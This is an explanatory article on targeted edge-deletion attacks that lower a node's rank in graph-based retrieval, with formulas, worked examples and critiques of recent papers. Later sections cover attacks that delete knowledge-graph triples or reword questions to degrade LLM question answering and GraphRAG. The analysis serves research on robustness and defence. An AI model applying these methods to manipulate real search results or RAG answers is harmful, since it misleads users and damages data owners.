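# Targeted edge-removal attacks that demote a node's rank in graph-based retrieval: how they work and how they are measured

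## Ranking nodes by the similarity of their embeddings

Graph-based retrieval is search over a network of linked items, such as papers that cite one another or products often bought together. The system represents the query and each item as lists of numbers of the same length, called embeddings, and ranks the items by how similar their embeddings are to the query's. An item's embedding depends on its neighbours as well as its own text, so someone who can delete a few links may be able to lower the item's rank without changing its text.

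Suppose a hypothetical paper on predicting protein shapes draws half its vocabulary from biology and half from computing. It has citation links to two biology papers and one computing paper, and it ranks second in a search for biology. Deleting the two biology links leaves its text unchanged but moves its embedding toward computing, and the paper drops to fourth.

*ROKSANA* (Hamidi Rad, Khosrojerdi and Bagheri, 2025) presents an open-source toolkit for testing this kind of search under attack. The toolkit is built for keyword search over graphs, and the paper names scientific literature search, knowledge graphs (networks of facts about people, places and things) and recommendation as areas where graph-based retrieval is growing. Recommendation can be treated as a graph problem if users and products are the nodes and purchases are the edges. Attackers have been interested in recommendation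 for some years, as the survey *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Graph Data* (Sun, Dou and colleagues, 2018) records.

### Graphs and message passing

A graph consists of nodes (here, papers) and edges (citations between them). Its adjacency matrix $A$ has one row and one column per node, with $A_{ij}=1$ if an edge joins nodes $i$ and $j$ and $0$ otherwise. The degree $d_i$ of node $i$ is its number of edges, which equals the sum of row $i$ of $A$. Each node also has a feature vector $x_i$ that describes its content numerically. Most work in this area uses the Cora citation graph as a test bed, where the features record which of 1,433 vocabulary words occur in each of 2,708 papers.

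*Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) ignores the direction of citations and counts 5,429 edges in Cora, so each paper is linked to about four others on average. *Adversarial Edge Perturbation Framework in Graph-based Retrieval* (Khosrojerdi, Hamidi Rad and Bagheri, 2026), which studies the attack in the example above, gives Cora 10,556 edges, almost certainly because it counts each link once in each direction.

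A graph neural network, the encoder from here on, starts from each node's features and updates the node's vector in layers. The final vector is the node's embedding. Each layer combines every node's current vector with those of its neighbours, multiplies the result by a matrix of learned weights and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. This process is called message passing. After one layer, a paper's vector reflects the papers it is linked to. After a second layer, it also reflects papers two steps away, because its neighbours' vectors already include information from their own neighbours. With two layers, an edge can therefore affect a paper's embedding even if it isn't connected directly to that paper.

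Encoders differ mostly in how they do the blending. In Kipf and Welling's graph convolutional network (GCN), the update for all nodes at once is

$$H^{(l+1)}=\sigma\!\left(\tilde D^{-1/2}\tilde A\,\tilde D^{-1/2}H^{(l)}W^{(l)}\right),\qquad \tilde A=A+I,$$

where $H^{(l)}$ holds the node vectors at layer $l$, $W^{(l)}$ is the learned matrix, $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function, and $\tilde D$ is the diagonal matrix of degrees after every node has received an edge to itself. Written for a single node, it is easier to read:

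$$h_i^{(l+1)}=\sigma\!\left(\sum_{j\in N(i)\cup\{i\}}\frac{h_j^{(l)}W^{(l)}}{\sqrt{(d_i+1)(d_j+1)}}\right),$$

with $N(i)$ the neighbours of $i$. The square root is the normalisation by degree. A paper with three links gives weight 0.35 to a neighbour that has no other links, and 0.05 to a neighbour with 99. A survey that cites everyone therefore contributes little to each paper it cites. Kipf and Welling's reason for adding the self-link before normalising was numerical: without that step, stacking many layers could make the values explode or vanish.

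GraphSAGE, from Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec (2017), in *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs*, keeps a node's own vector apart from those of its neighbours. It first aggregates the neighbours' vectors, then places the node's own vector beside the result and passes the pair through a learned layer. *Inclusion of Domain-Knowledge into GNNs using Mode-Directed Inverse Entailment* (2021) writes out the version that takes a plain average:

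$$h_u^{(k)}=\sigma\!\left(h_u^{(k-1)}\Theta_1^{(k)}+\frac{1}{|N(u)|}\sum_{v\in N(u)}h_v^{(k-1)}\Theta_2^{(k)}\right).$$

The matrices $\Theta_1$ and $\Theta_2$ are learned in training and determine how much a node's own content counts relative to its neighbours' content. A neighbour's degree does not appear in the formula, so a neighbour that loses one of its other links keeps the same weight, whereas in a GCN its weight increases.

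According to *Machine Learning on Graphs* (2020), GraphSAGE also samples a fixed number of neighbours at random in each layer, whereas a GCN uses all of them. This sampling makes the encoder less dependent on one fixed graph and helps it generalise to new ones. It also means that an attacker who deletes a link the sample misses changes nothing in that pass.

### From vectors to ranks

Cosine similarity measures the agreement between an embedding $z_v$ and a query vector $q$:

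$$\cos(z_v,q)=\frac{z_v\cdot q}{\lVert z_v\rVert\,\lVert q\rVert}.$$

It runs from $-1$ to $1$ and depends only on the directions of the two vectors, so doubling every number in an embedding leaves the score where it was. The candidate set $C$ contains the nodes that compete for a place in the results, which may be the whole graph or some part of it. The rank of a target node $t$ is one plus the number of candidates that score higher:

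$$r(t)=1+\bigl|\{v\in C:\cos(z_v,q)>\cos(z_t,q)\}\bigr|.$$

Rank 1 is best, and a growing number is bad news for the target.

Suppose the protein paper has features $(1,1)$, where the first number represents biology and the second computing. Its two biology neighbours each have features $(1,0)$, and its computing neighbour has $(0,1)$. The query is $(1,0)$, every neighbour has degree 3, and the encoder is a single GCN layer without the learned matrix. The paper's own features and those of its neighbours then each get weight $1/4$, so its embedding is $(0.75, 0.5)$, which has a cosine of 0.83 with the query. Removing the two biology links reduces the paper's degree to 1. Its own features now get weight $1/2$ and the computing neighbour's get 0.35, so the embedding becomes $(0.5, 0.85)$ and the cosine falls to 0.51. If four rivals elsewhere in the graph score 0.90, 0.75, 0.60 and 0.40, the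 paper drops from second to fourth.

The averaging form of GraphSAGE, simplified in the same way, gives the paper a score of 0.78 before the two deletions and 0.45 after. These scores differ from the GCN's, but the ranks are the same. The ranks could easily have differed too, since a rank depends on the rivals' scores. If no rival had scored between 0.51 and 0.83, the deletions would not have lowered the paper's rank under the GCN.

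If the query is text, the system must convert it into a vector $q$ in the same space as the node embeddings. On a graph like Cora, the system can treat the query as a very short paper without links. It marks the query's words in a vector of 1,433 positions and runs that vector through the encoder. Hamidi Rad and colleagues give a similar code example for ROKSANA, but it passes the search function the feature vector of a paper already in the graph, so the "keywords" are that paper's own words.

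If the query is itself a node, as in a "more papers like this one" button, $q$ can be that node's embedding. The query then also depends on the graph, so deleting an edge near both the query node and the target changes both embeddings. *Adversarial Edge Perturbation Framework in Graph-based Retrieval* requires only that $q$ have as many entries as the embeddings, and does not specify whether it comes from words or from a node.

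### Training an encoder without labels

The matrices $W$ and $\Theta$ must be learned. Kipf and Welling trained theirs on papers with known subject labels, which a search system may not have. Contrastive learning trains the matrices without labels. At each step, the training program makes two altered copies of the graph, called views, by randomly deleting some edges and blanking some features. It runs the same encoder on both, so that node $i$ gets a vector $u_i$ from one view and $v_i$ from the other. Then it adjusts the encoder to make $u_i$ and $v_i$ similar to each other and dissimilar to the vectors of all other nodes.

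Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Graph Contrastive Learning with Adaptive Augmentation*, whose method goes by the name GCA and appeared at the Web Conference in 2021, maximise the average over all nodes of

$$\ell(u_i,v_i)=\log\frac{e^{\theta(u_i,v_i)/\tau}}{e^{\theta(u_i,v_i)/\tau}+\sum_{k\neq i}e^{\theta(u_i,v_k)/\tau}+\sum_{k\neq i}e^{\theta(u_i,u_k)/\tau}},$$

together with the same expression with the views swapped. Here $\theta$ is the cosine similarity of the two vectors after a small extra network has transformed them, and $\tau$ is a constant that sets how heavily the closest competitors count.

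What GCA added to earlier methods was a choice of *which* edges to drop. It scores each edge by the centrality of its two ends, a measure of a node's importance such as its degree, and takes the logarithm $s_{uv}$ of their average. The edge then disappears from a view with probability

$$p_{uv}=\min\!\left(\frac{s_{\max}-s_{uv}}{s_{\max}-\mu_s}\,p_e,\;p_\tau\right),$$

where $\mu_s$ is the mean score, $p_e$ sets the overall rate and $p_\tau$ is a ceiling. An edge of average score goes with probability $p_e$, as long as that is below the ceiling. The most central edge never goes. The idea is that an encoder that learns to ignore the loss of peripheral links will concentrate on the important ones.

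Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does Dropping Edges Usually Outperform Adding Edges in Graph Contrastive Learning?*, asked why graph contrastive learning methods delete edges and rarely add them. They define an error passing rate, the share of message weight in a GCN that travels along edges between nodes of different classes. If this rate is the same number $k$ at every node, wrongly deleting an edge within a class raises it in proportion to $k$, and wrongly adding an edge between classes raises it in proportion to $1-k$. On the nine graphs they measured, the rate lies between 0.08 and 0.35. Cora's is 0.168, so a wrong addition there raises the rate about five times as much as a wrong deletion. The assumption of a uniform $k$ is strong, but the gap between the two effects is wide.

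EPAGCL, the paper's own method, therefore deletes edges in both views and adds them in only one. Its deletion rates for Cora are 0.2 and 0.3, chosen from a search between 0.1 and 0.6. The paper is inconsistent about which edges are more likely to be dropped. According to the text, they are the edges whose loss has a small effect on the error rate, which are those between high-degree nodes, in contrast to GCA. But in the printed formula, the drop probability rises with the size of the effect, so edges between low-degree nodes are more likely to be dropped, much as in GCA.

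This matters for edge-removal attacks because *Adversarial Edge Perturbation Framework in Graph-based Retrieval* cites Xu and colleagues for the unsupervised framework it uses to train both its GCN and its GraphSAGE encoder. If it follows their method, the encoder under attack was trained entirely on graphs with missing edges, using a loss that favors keeping each node's vector nearly the same despite the deletions. The 2026 paper reports neither its deletion rates nor its number of layers, so readers can't tell how much exposure to missing edges its encoders had. Xu and colleagues derive their theory for GCNs and use a GCN as their encoder, so applying the framework to GraphSAGE extends it beyond their work.

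Such training should make an encoder harder to attack, but there is little reason to expect it to be immune. Training deletes random edges across the graph, whereas an attacker picks the most damaging edges around a single node. The loss is also satisfied once a node's two vectors are closer to each other than to any other node's, which still allows small shifts that can reorder very similar papers. Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues tested ranking. They measured how well a simple classifier could predict subject labels from the embeddings, and a good score on that task does not guarantee a stable order of search results.

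### When the attacker acts and what the attacker knows

An attacker can remove edges before or after the encoder is trained. Removing them before training is called a poisoning attack. The encoder then learns from the damaged graph, so every embedding can change, including those of the rivals and the query. In an evasion attack, the attacker removes edges after training, so the learned matrices stay fixed and only nodes within message-passing distance of the deleted edges get new embeddings. Sun and colleagues express both attacks in one formula, where they differ only in whether the encoder's parameters come from training on the altered graph or the original. ROKSANA's printed example is a poisoning attack because it trains a fresh GCN after the edges are removed.

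Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has to the encoder. A white-box attacker knows the encoder fully, including its learned weights and its gradients (how the output responds to small changes in the input). A gray-box attacker knows part of this, and a black-box attacker sees only inputs and outputs. Definitions of "black-box" vary. Sun and colleagues let a black-box attacker only query the model on some samples, and infer that such an attacker generally cannot poison it. *Adversarial Edge Perturbation Framework in Graph-based Retrieval* describes its attack as black-box poisoning, which is possible under its definition because the attacker may also observe the graph's structure and the embeddings.

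## Fixing the attacker's goal, access and budget

The attacker wants to delete a few edges so that a target node $t$ falls as far as possible in the ranking. If $G$ is the original graph and $D$ the set of deleted edges, the attacker's problem is

$$\max_{D\subseteq F_t,\;|D|\le B}\;\mathbb{E}_{q\sim Q_t}\bigl[\,r(t;\,G\setminus D,\,q,\,\theta_D)-r(t;\,G,\,q,\,\theta)\,\bigr].$$

The bracketed term is the rank demotion for a query $q$, which is the target's rank after the deletions minus its rank before. $F_t$ is the set of edges the attacker may delete, and the budget $B$ is the maximum number of deletions for one target. $Q_t$ describes the queries for which the target should drop in rank. The encoder has weights $\theta$ before the attack and $\theta_D$ afterwards. Two studies that both report rank demotion at $B=3$ may have solved different problems if they chose $F_t$, $Q_t$ or $\theta_D$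 differently.

The budget in *Adversarial Edge Perturbation Framework in Graph-based Retrieval* contains a slip. With $E$ the original edge set and $E'$ the altered one, its constraint reads $|E'|-|E|\le B$. Deleting edges makes $E'$ smaller than $E$, so the left side is negative and every deletion attack satisfies the constraint. An attacker with $B=1$ could delete every link in Cora. The corrected form is

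$$E'\subseteq E,\qquad |E\setminus E'|\le B.$$

The error probably did not affect the results, since the paper caps the number of edges at $B$ when selecting them. Its definition also specifies only the single most damaging edge, although the experiments delete up to five.

A budget of "at most $B$" deletions, unlike "exactly $B$", lets the attacker stop early, which matters because an extra deletion can move the target back up the ranking. The protein paper from the earlier example drops from second to fourth when the attacker deletes its two biology links. If the attacker also deletes its one computing link, the paper has no links left and its embedding is just its own features, $(1,1)$. Its cosine with the query then rises from 0.51 to 0.71, and it returns to third. An attacker with $B=3$ should therefore stop at two deletions.

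Neither of the two 2026 papers on this attack gives a rule for stopping early. Both methods score edges one at a time and remove those with the highest scores. The second paper, *Graph Poisoning for Node Rank Manipulation* (Hosseini, Hamidi Rad and colleagues, 2026), comes from an overlapping Toronto group. Its method allows no score below zero, so the scores never show that another deletion would harm the attack.

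### Which edges, and how many

Khosrojerdi and colleagues define the problem over all edges of the graph, but their attack scores only incident edges, those with the target at one end. Hosseini and colleagues restrict the problem to incident edges from the start. On Cora, limiting the attack to incident edges reduces the search from more than 5,000 edges to about four for an average paper.

The restriction also rules out some attacks that would work. *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) derives, for a linear simplification, that a node has no influence on the target's predicted class if it is more steps away than the encoder has layers. Closer nodes can have influence, and because the GCN weights neighbours by degree, a deletion one step further away can also affect the target. If the attacker deletes one of the computing neighbour's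 *other* links, that neighbour's weight in the protein paper's embedding rises from 0.25 to 0.29, and the protein paper's cosine with the biology query falls from 0.83 to 0.81, although all the protein paper's own links are intact. In the one-layer averaging GraphSAGE, the same deletion does not change the protein paper's embedding.

The target's rank also depends on its competitors' scores. An attacker who may delete any edge could demote the target by removing links that lower those scores, without changing the edges around the target. An attacker limited to the target's own edges mostly can't do this, except when a deleted edge connects the target to a competitor. The damage measured under that limit is therefore a lower bound on what $B$ deletions anywhere in the graph could do.

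Both 2026 papers give every target the same budget, from one to five edges. Five deletions can isolate an average paper in Cora. The average product in Amazon-Photo, one of the graphs Hosseini and colleagues use, has about 31 links (assuming the published edge count includes both directions), so five deletions remove only about a sixth.

The budget can also be set as a share $\rho$ of the target's degree $d_t$, so that $B_t=\lfloor\rho\, d_t\rfloor$. At $\rho=0.1$, every node with fewer than ten links gets a budget of zero, which rules out most targets on a citation graph. Rounding up instead guarantees each linked node at least one deletion. A fixed number of deletions suits an attacker who must spend resources on each one, whereas a share is better for comparing how well different nodes resist attack.

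The meaning of "edge" also needs checking, because software often stores an undirected link as two entries, one for each direction. The ROKSANA toolkit reports the number of removed edges both with and without the reversed copies. Its published code for one attack, which picks the neighbour with the highest PageRank (a measure of a node's importance in the link structure), removes one stored entry per target and leaves the reversed copy in place. On a graph stored in both directions, the link therefore remains in one direction. If that direction carries messages into the target, the target still receives the neighbour's vector.

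### Retraining, queries and targets

Both papers call their attacks poisoning but present the absence of retraining as an advantage. If the encoder is never retrained after the deletions, then $\theta_D=\theta$ and the attack is evasion under the usual definition. Neither paper states whether the encoder was retrained before the final ranks were measured.

If the encoder is fixed and does no random sampling, any demotion comes from the deletions alone. Retraining from a new random start also moves the embeddings, so ranks can shift even if no edges are deleted. A study that retrains therefore needs to train several encoders on the intact graph as a control and measure how much the target's rank varies between them. It must also re-encode the query with each new encoder, because encoders trained from different random starts may not use the same coordinates.

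Khosrojerdi and colleagues define the attack for a single query vector. Hosseini and colleagues instead use the target's average similarity over a distribution of queries:

$$J(G;v_t)=\mathbb{E}_{q\sim Q(v_t)}\bigl[s(q,v_t)\bigr].$$

They don't specify the distribution, and that choice can determine whether an attack is worthwhile. Suppose half the relevant searches for the protein paper are for biology and half are for computing. Deleting its two biology links lowers its cosine with the biology query from 0.83 to 0.51 but raises its cosine with the computing query from 0.55 to 0.86, so the average only falls from 0.69 to 0.68. The deletion helps an attacker who cares only about biology searches, but does almost nothing for one who cares about both. Lowering $J$ also doesn't guarantee a worse rank, because $J$ measures similarity.

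Neither paper states how the targets were chosen, and ROKSANA leaves the choice to the user. Random targets give an average over the whole graph, most of which searchers never see. If every paper in PubMed, a citation graph of 19,717 papers, is a candidate, half rank below 9,858th for any query. A fall from 12,000th to 12,050th adds 50 to the score but makes no practical difference. Targets from the first page of results would be closer to what an attacker cares about. They also have the most room to fall, since a target can lose at most $|C|-r(t)$ places, where $C$ is the set of candidates.

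Researchers can also select targets by degree. *GraphToxin* (2025) studies a different attack, which reconstructs data a graph model was supposed to forget. As its worst case, it tests single-node removal on the 10% of nodes with the highest degrees, on the grounds that influential nodes, such as celebrities in a social network, attract more attackers. For edge deletion with a fixed budget, choosing high-degree targets would probably make the system look safer than it is, because each deletion removes only a small part of what reaches a well-connected node.

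### What "black-box" means in the two 2026 papers

A reader might expect a black-box attacker to work from the graph and the search results. Both papers assume more.

The edge-scoring model of Khosrojerdi and colleagues takes as input the embeddings of the two nodes an edge connects and, optionally, their degrees. A search service that shows only an ordered list of results doesn't reveal embeddings. Anyone who has all the embeddings and the query vector can compute the entire ranking.

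In Hosseini and colleagues' version, the attacker observes $J$, the similarity score itself. Many services don't publish that either.

The larger assumption is that the attacker can get training examples, since both methods learn from the measured effect of removing an edge, which one paper records as a change in rank and the other as a change in similarity. Hosseini and colleagues evaluate $J$ once on the intact graph and once more for every incident edge, so a training target with 31 links takes 32 evaluations. To run these on the live system, the attacker would have to delete real links, wait for new embeddings and then restore the links. Running them on a private copy requires the encoder, and an attacker with a working copy of the encoder has something close to white-box access, whether or not the method uses the weights. The attacker could also train a substitute encoder on the public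 graph, but neither paper reports testing whether edges chosen this way work equally well against the real encoder.

*Blackknife* (2026) uses the term more strictly. Its attacker sends no queries to the model under attack, observes only one-hop neighbourhoods and relies on a local stand-in model, which misses structural changes farther away. The attack applies to graphs with several types of nodes and links, and pairs every deletion with an addition of the same type so that each target's degree stays the same. According to the paper, independent additions and deletions can shift the targets' degrees, which a detector could look for. An attack that only deletes incident edges cannot avoid such shifts, because each deletion lowers the target's degree by one.

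### Who can delete an edge

*Adversarial Edge Perturbation Framework in Graph-based Retrieval* describes its setting as "both realistic and consequential" because subtle changes to the graph before training can distort the embeddings and alter the ranking. That supports "consequential", but whether the setting is realistic depends on who could make the changes, which the paper does not specify.

A link in a citation graph records that one published paper cites another. The database's operator, or someone who has broken into the database, can delete that link, but a rival author can't. Links between products often bought together come from customers' past orders, so a competitor can't delete those either. Members of a social network can usually cut their own connections, but not those between other people. The person able to delete a link therefore usually controls one end of it or runs the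 system, and an operator has simpler ways to demote a result.

Links also go missing by accident, for example when software fails to read a reference. An operator worried about such losses can still use a deletion attack to estimate how much damage a few unlucky ones could do.

Outsiders can more easily attack knowledge graphs that anyone can edit. *LoSA* (Pokharel, Sharma et al., 2025) tests a deletion-only attack on MST5, a system that answers questions from such graphs. MST5 translates a question into a formal query and runs it on DBpedia or Wikidata, two very large public collections of facts stored as triples, such as (France, capital, Paris). The attacker can see the graph and MST5's answers but not MST5's internals, and may delete up to $k$ triples around the correct answer.

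Pokharel and colleagues started with 486 questions and kept the 208 that had a valid answer matching an entity in the graph. They counted an attack as successful only if the system gave a different answer, so an empty answer meant the attack had failed.

| Triples deleted ($k$) | Success on DBpedia | Success on Wikidata |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30.9% | 9.8% |
| 5 | 31.1% | 5.6% |
| 7 | 33.3% | 11.4% |
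| 9 | 25.6% | 9.9% |
| 11 | 23.1% | 8.9% |

If empty answers also count as successes, the rates rise to about 70% on DBpedia and 60% on Wikidata. Deletion was much better at removing an answer than at replacing it with a wrong one. The decline after seven deletions again reflects a budget of exactly $k$ deletions rather than at most $k$. The attack deletes the first $k$ triples on its list, and with larger budgets the system mostly returned nothing. An attacker who could stop early would never do worse with a larger budget. The attack had little effect on other questions, for which the system's F1 score (a combined measure of correct and complete answers, with a maximum of 1) was 0.978 at $k=7$.

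The experiments used stored copies of the two graphs, from 2016 and 2020, so they don't show how long a deletion on the live Wikidata would last before another editor reversed it. Pokharel and colleagues mention coordinated misinformation campaigns on Wikidata as evidence that the threat is real, but the page they cite lists political editing incidents on *Wikipedia*.

An attacker may not need access to the graph if software builds it from documents. *LogicPoison*, by Xiao, Chen and colleagues, implicitly corrupts the logical connections in such a graph without changing the surface meaning of the text.

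In *DMI-RAG*, a poster at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, Fei, Fei and colleagues instead assume that the attacker can write directly to the knowledge graph. The attacker can insert edges, delete them or change the relation that an edge stands for, and may alter 10, 20 or 30% of all edges. On a graph the size of PubMed, 10% would be more than 4,400 links, whereas the two ranking papers allow five. When 30% of edges were altered, the share of exactly correct answers from a language model with ordinary fine-tuning fell from 38.2% to 19.5%. But Fei and colleagues mixed the three kinds of corruption in equal parts, so their results include no figure for deletion alone.

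### An insider who edits the evidence for one query

*GraphRAG-LTM* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is unusual in saying which kind of person each level of access represents. It studies GraphRAG, in which a large language model answers from retrieved passages that a graph of facts helps to select. In the main set-up, the system retrieves ten passages for a question, collects the triplets (three-part facts) extracted from them, follows the graph to related evidence and gives the model at most ten passages.

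The first attacker sees how the passages rank and makes small changes to the question's wording that keep its meaning close. This attacker represents an outside user of a service that shows its sources. Someone who rewords their own question mainly spoils their own answer, so this level works better as a test of fragility than as a threat. The second attacker also has the retriever's gradients, as with an open-source retriever or a compromised service. The third keeps the second attacker's reworded question and can also delete triplets from the evidence graph that the system assembles for that question. Tang and colleagues use this third attacker to represent an insider or a compromised component that can access the graph for each query but doesn't control the full graph.

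The third attacker deletes 5% of the triplets in that evidence graph. It starts with bridge triplets, which connect the central entity of one document to that of another. If there are too few of these to reach 5%, it deletes other triplets as well.

Tang and colleagues measured answer F1, the word overlap with the reference answer, and retrieval F1, the overlap between the retrieved sentences and those the dataset marks as needed. In one setting, using HotpotQA questions that require several pieces of evidence, answer F1 fell from 52.3% without an attack to 37.6% under the first attacker, 26.2% under the second and 23.7% under the third. Almost all of that drop came from rewording the question. Averaged over three datasets and three retrievers, with LLaMA3-8B as the language model, cutting edges lowered answer F1 only from 14.7% to 13.9%. Retrieval F1 fell more, from 32.8% to 30.9% on average,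 and it fell in all 18 combinations of dataset, retriever and language model.

A separate test on HotpotQA with a different retriever, BGE, shows how the cuts interact with the wording. The figures are retrieval F1.

| Question | Graph intact | Bridge triplets cut |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.383 | 0.370 |
| Reworded using rankings | 0.379 | 0.313 |
| Reworded using gradients | 0.335 | 0.318 |

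Tang and colleagues suggest that the graph can recover relevant evidence after a mild rewording and that cutting bridges prevents this. The middle row fits that explanation well. The bottom row gives it little support, since the cuts cause a drop of 0.017 there, hardly more than the 0.013 drop with the original question. The combination with less access to the retriever even damaged retrieval slightly more than the one with more access.

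The choice of triplets to delete also affected answer F1. With the original questions, cutting bridges lowered it in this setting from 55.8% to 52.8%, while deleting 5% of the triplets at random lowered it to 55.3%.

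## What deleting one edge does to the target's rank

The choice of edge also matters for a ranking, so an attacker needs to know how each deletion would affect the target. For a linear encoder, a short calculation gives the exact change in the target's embedding.

### The paths a deletion removes

An encoder with $k$ layers and no nonlinearity between them produces the embeddings $Z=A^kXW$, where $X$ holds one row of features per node and $W$ is the product of the layers' learned matrices. Here $A$ also includes a link from each node to itself, so that a node keeps its own features. The entry $(A^k)_{tv}$ counts the $k$-step paths from the target $t$ to node $v$, including paths that revisit nodes or use a self-link to stay in place for a step. Leaving $W$ aside, the target's embedding is the sum of the features of every node within $k$ steps, with each node counted once for each path to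 it.

Deleting the edge between $i$ and $j$ gives a new matrix $A'=A+\Delta A$, where $\Delta A$ has $-1$ in the two entries for that edge and $0$ elsewhere. Then

$$A'^k-A^k=\sum_{l=1}^{k}A^{l-1}\,\Delta A\,A'^{\,k-l}.$$

To check this, replace $\Delta A$ with $A'-A$. Each term becomes $A^{l-1}A'^{\,k-l+1}-A^{l}A'^{\,k-l}$, and successive terms cancel until only $A'^k-A^k$ remains. The target's row gives the change in its embedding:

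$$\Delta z_t=-\sum_{l=1}^{k}\Bigl[(A^{l-1})_{ti}\,(A'^{\,k-l}XW)_j+(A^{l-1})_{tj}\,(A'^{\,k-l}XW)_i\Bigr].$$

Term $l$ covers the lost paths that cross the deleted edge for the last time at step $l$. Before that step, a path can use any edge in the old graph, and afterwards it can use only edges in the new one. Every lost path has exactly one last crossing, so the sum counts it once.

With one layer, a target that loses its link to $j$ loses $j$'s features. With two layers, it loses two copies of them, because a two-step path can include a self-loop at either end of the link. It also loses the copy of its own features that travelled to $j$ and back, and one copy of the features of each of $j$'s other neighbours.

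*Adversarial Edge Perturbation Framework in Graph-based Retrieval* gives a similar expansion without the minus sign, so deleting a link would add the neighbour's vector a second time. It also does not specify whether the summed vectors come from the old graph or the new one. Hosseini and colleagues use the old matrix on both sides of $\Delta A$, which makes their version a first-order approximation. This approximation counts a path that crosses the edge twice as two losses, so in the two-layer case it subtracts two copies of the target's own features when the target loses only one.

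### Reweighting the links that remain

A GCN replaces $A$ with the normalised matrix $\hat A$, whose entries are $1/\sqrt{(d_i+1)(d_j+1)}$ for linked nodes. The expansion still holds because it uses only matrix algebra. But deleting an edge now changes more than two entries of the matrix, because it lowers the degrees of both endpoints, and every weight at those nodes depends on their degrees.

Kenlay, Thanou and Dong (2021), in *Interpretable Stability Bounds for Spectral Graph Filters*, separate these effects for a normalised matrix without self-links. If the target loses its link to $j$, the absolute changes in its row of the matrix add up to

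$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_td_j}}+\sum_{v\in N(t)\setminus\{j\}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{(d_t-1)\,d_v}}-\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_td_v}}\right).$$

The first term is the weight of the lost link, and the sum is the weight added to the surviving links. Suppose the target has four links, all to nodes of degree 4. Deleting one removes a weight of 0.25 and raises the weight of each of the other three from 0.25 to 0.289, adding 0.116 in total. If all the neighbours have the same degree, the added weight is between 41% and 50% of the lost weight, however many links the target has.

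Most of this extra weight doesn't affect cosine similarity, because the deletion multiplies all the surviving neighbours' weights by the same factor and cosine similarity ignores the length of a vector. In a one-layer GCN, the reweighting also changes the vector's direction, because the target's own features, which represent the paper's text, gain more weight through the self-link than its neighbours' features do. Their relative gain is a factor of $\sqrt{(d_t+1)/d_t}$, or 15% for a target that starts with three links.

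In a two-layer GCN, the weight of node $v$ in the embedding of node $u$ is

$$[\hat A^2]_{uv}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde d_u\tilde d_v}}\sum_w\frac{\tilde a_{uw}\,\tilde a_{wv}}{\tilde d_w},$$

where the tildes mean that the self-links count. Within the sum, a deletion changes only the terms whose middle node $w$ is an end of the deleted edge. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (2018) uses this to update each weight in constant time, without multiplying the matrices again.

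In the plain sum, deleting an edge affects the target only if the edge's nearer end is within $k-1$ steps of the target, since otherwise no path of length $k$ to the target can cross the edge. With degree normalisation, the limit is $k$ steps, as with the computing neighbour's other links in the protein example.

The averaging form of GraphSAGE behaves differently. If $m$ is the average of the neighbours' vectors, deleting neighbour $j$ changes it by

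$$m'-m=\frac{m-x_j}{d_t-1}.$$

In a one-layer encoder, removing a neighbour that matches the average of the target's neighbours has no effect, however relevant that neighbour is to the query. When a neighbour differs from the average by a given amount, the effect of removing it shrinks as the target's number of links grows.

### A target with three neighbours

Let the target have features $(1,1)$ and three neighbours, $a=(4,0)$, $b=(1,1)$ and $c=(0,2)$. The one-layer encoder sums these four vectors, so the target's embedding is $(6,4)$. The query is $(1,0)$. Six rivals score 0.95, 0.90, 0.84, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.40, and none of the deletions changes these scores. The neighbours are not in the candidate set.

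| Links deleted | Embedding | Similarity | Rank | Rank demotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (6, 4) | 0.832 | 4 | |
| $a$ | (2, 4) | 0.447 | 6 | 2 |
| $b$ | (5, 3) | 0.857 | 3 | −1 |
| $c$ | (6, 2) | 0.949 | 2 | −2 |
| $a$, $b$ | (1, 3) | 0.316 | 7 | 3 |
| $a$, $c$ | (2, 2) | 0.707 | 4 | 0 |
| $b$, $c$ | (5, 1) | 0.981 | 1 | −3 |
| $a$, $b$, $c$ | (1, 1) | 0.707 | 4 | 0 |

Two of the three single deletions promote the target, which also happens in the published experiments. Neighbour $c$ has nothing in common with the query, so removing it improves the target's match. Neighbour $b$ partly matches the query (its cosine is 0.71), but less well than the target's embedding does, so removing it also improves the target's match.

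After the attacker has deleted $a$, however, deleting $b$ has the opposite effect and pushes the target from sixth to seventh. Without $a$ the embedding points mostly away from the query, and $b$ is now the better match of the two. For a small loss in the direction of a vector $x$, calculus gives the condition for the similarity to fall:

$$\cos(x,q)>\cos(x,z_t)\,\cos(z_t,q).$$

For $b$, the left side is always 0.71. The right side is larger with all the links in place (0.82) but smaller after $a$ is removed (0.42). So whether a link helps or hurts the target depends on the target's other links.

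For the same reason, the effects of separate deletions on rank and similarity aren't additive. Deleting $a$ alone lowers the target by two places and deleting $b$ alone raises it by one, a net drop of one place, but deleting both lowers it by three. The separate changes in similarity sum to −0.36, but the joint change is −0.52.

An attacker who tests each link only once, on the intact graph, can't see this. If they delete only links that lower the rank by themselves, they stop after $a$ and never push the target to seventh place. If they are allowed three deletions and use all of them, the target returns to fourth, where it started. If they retested the remaining links after each deletion, they would delete $a$, then $b$, and then stop.

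Hosseini and colleagues clip the training label to zero when a deletion raises the similarity, so $b$ and $c$ in this example would get the same label. An attacker who can delete two edges would then have no reason to prefer either as the second deletion, although deleting $b$ puts the target in seventh place and deleting $c$ puts it in fourth.

These results depend little on the simple encoder. If each neighbour has degree 3, a one-layer GCN without learned weights produces the same eight ranks, with similarities that differ by at most 0.07. The averaging GraphSAGE changes one rank, putting the target fourth when only $b$ is deleted.

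### Estimating the effect from a derivative

Real encoders have nonlinear functions between their layers, so the exact expansion does not apply to them. One alternative is to let the edge's weight vary from 1 (present) to 0 (deleted), measure how fast the similarity changes as the weight starts to fall, and assume that rate stays constant until the weight reaches 0.

Heo, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Functions for Edge Edits in Non-Convex Graph Neural Networks*, do this for an arbitrary measure $f$ of the encoder's output. If $\epsilon$ controls the weight of the edge and $\theta$ the encoder's parameters,

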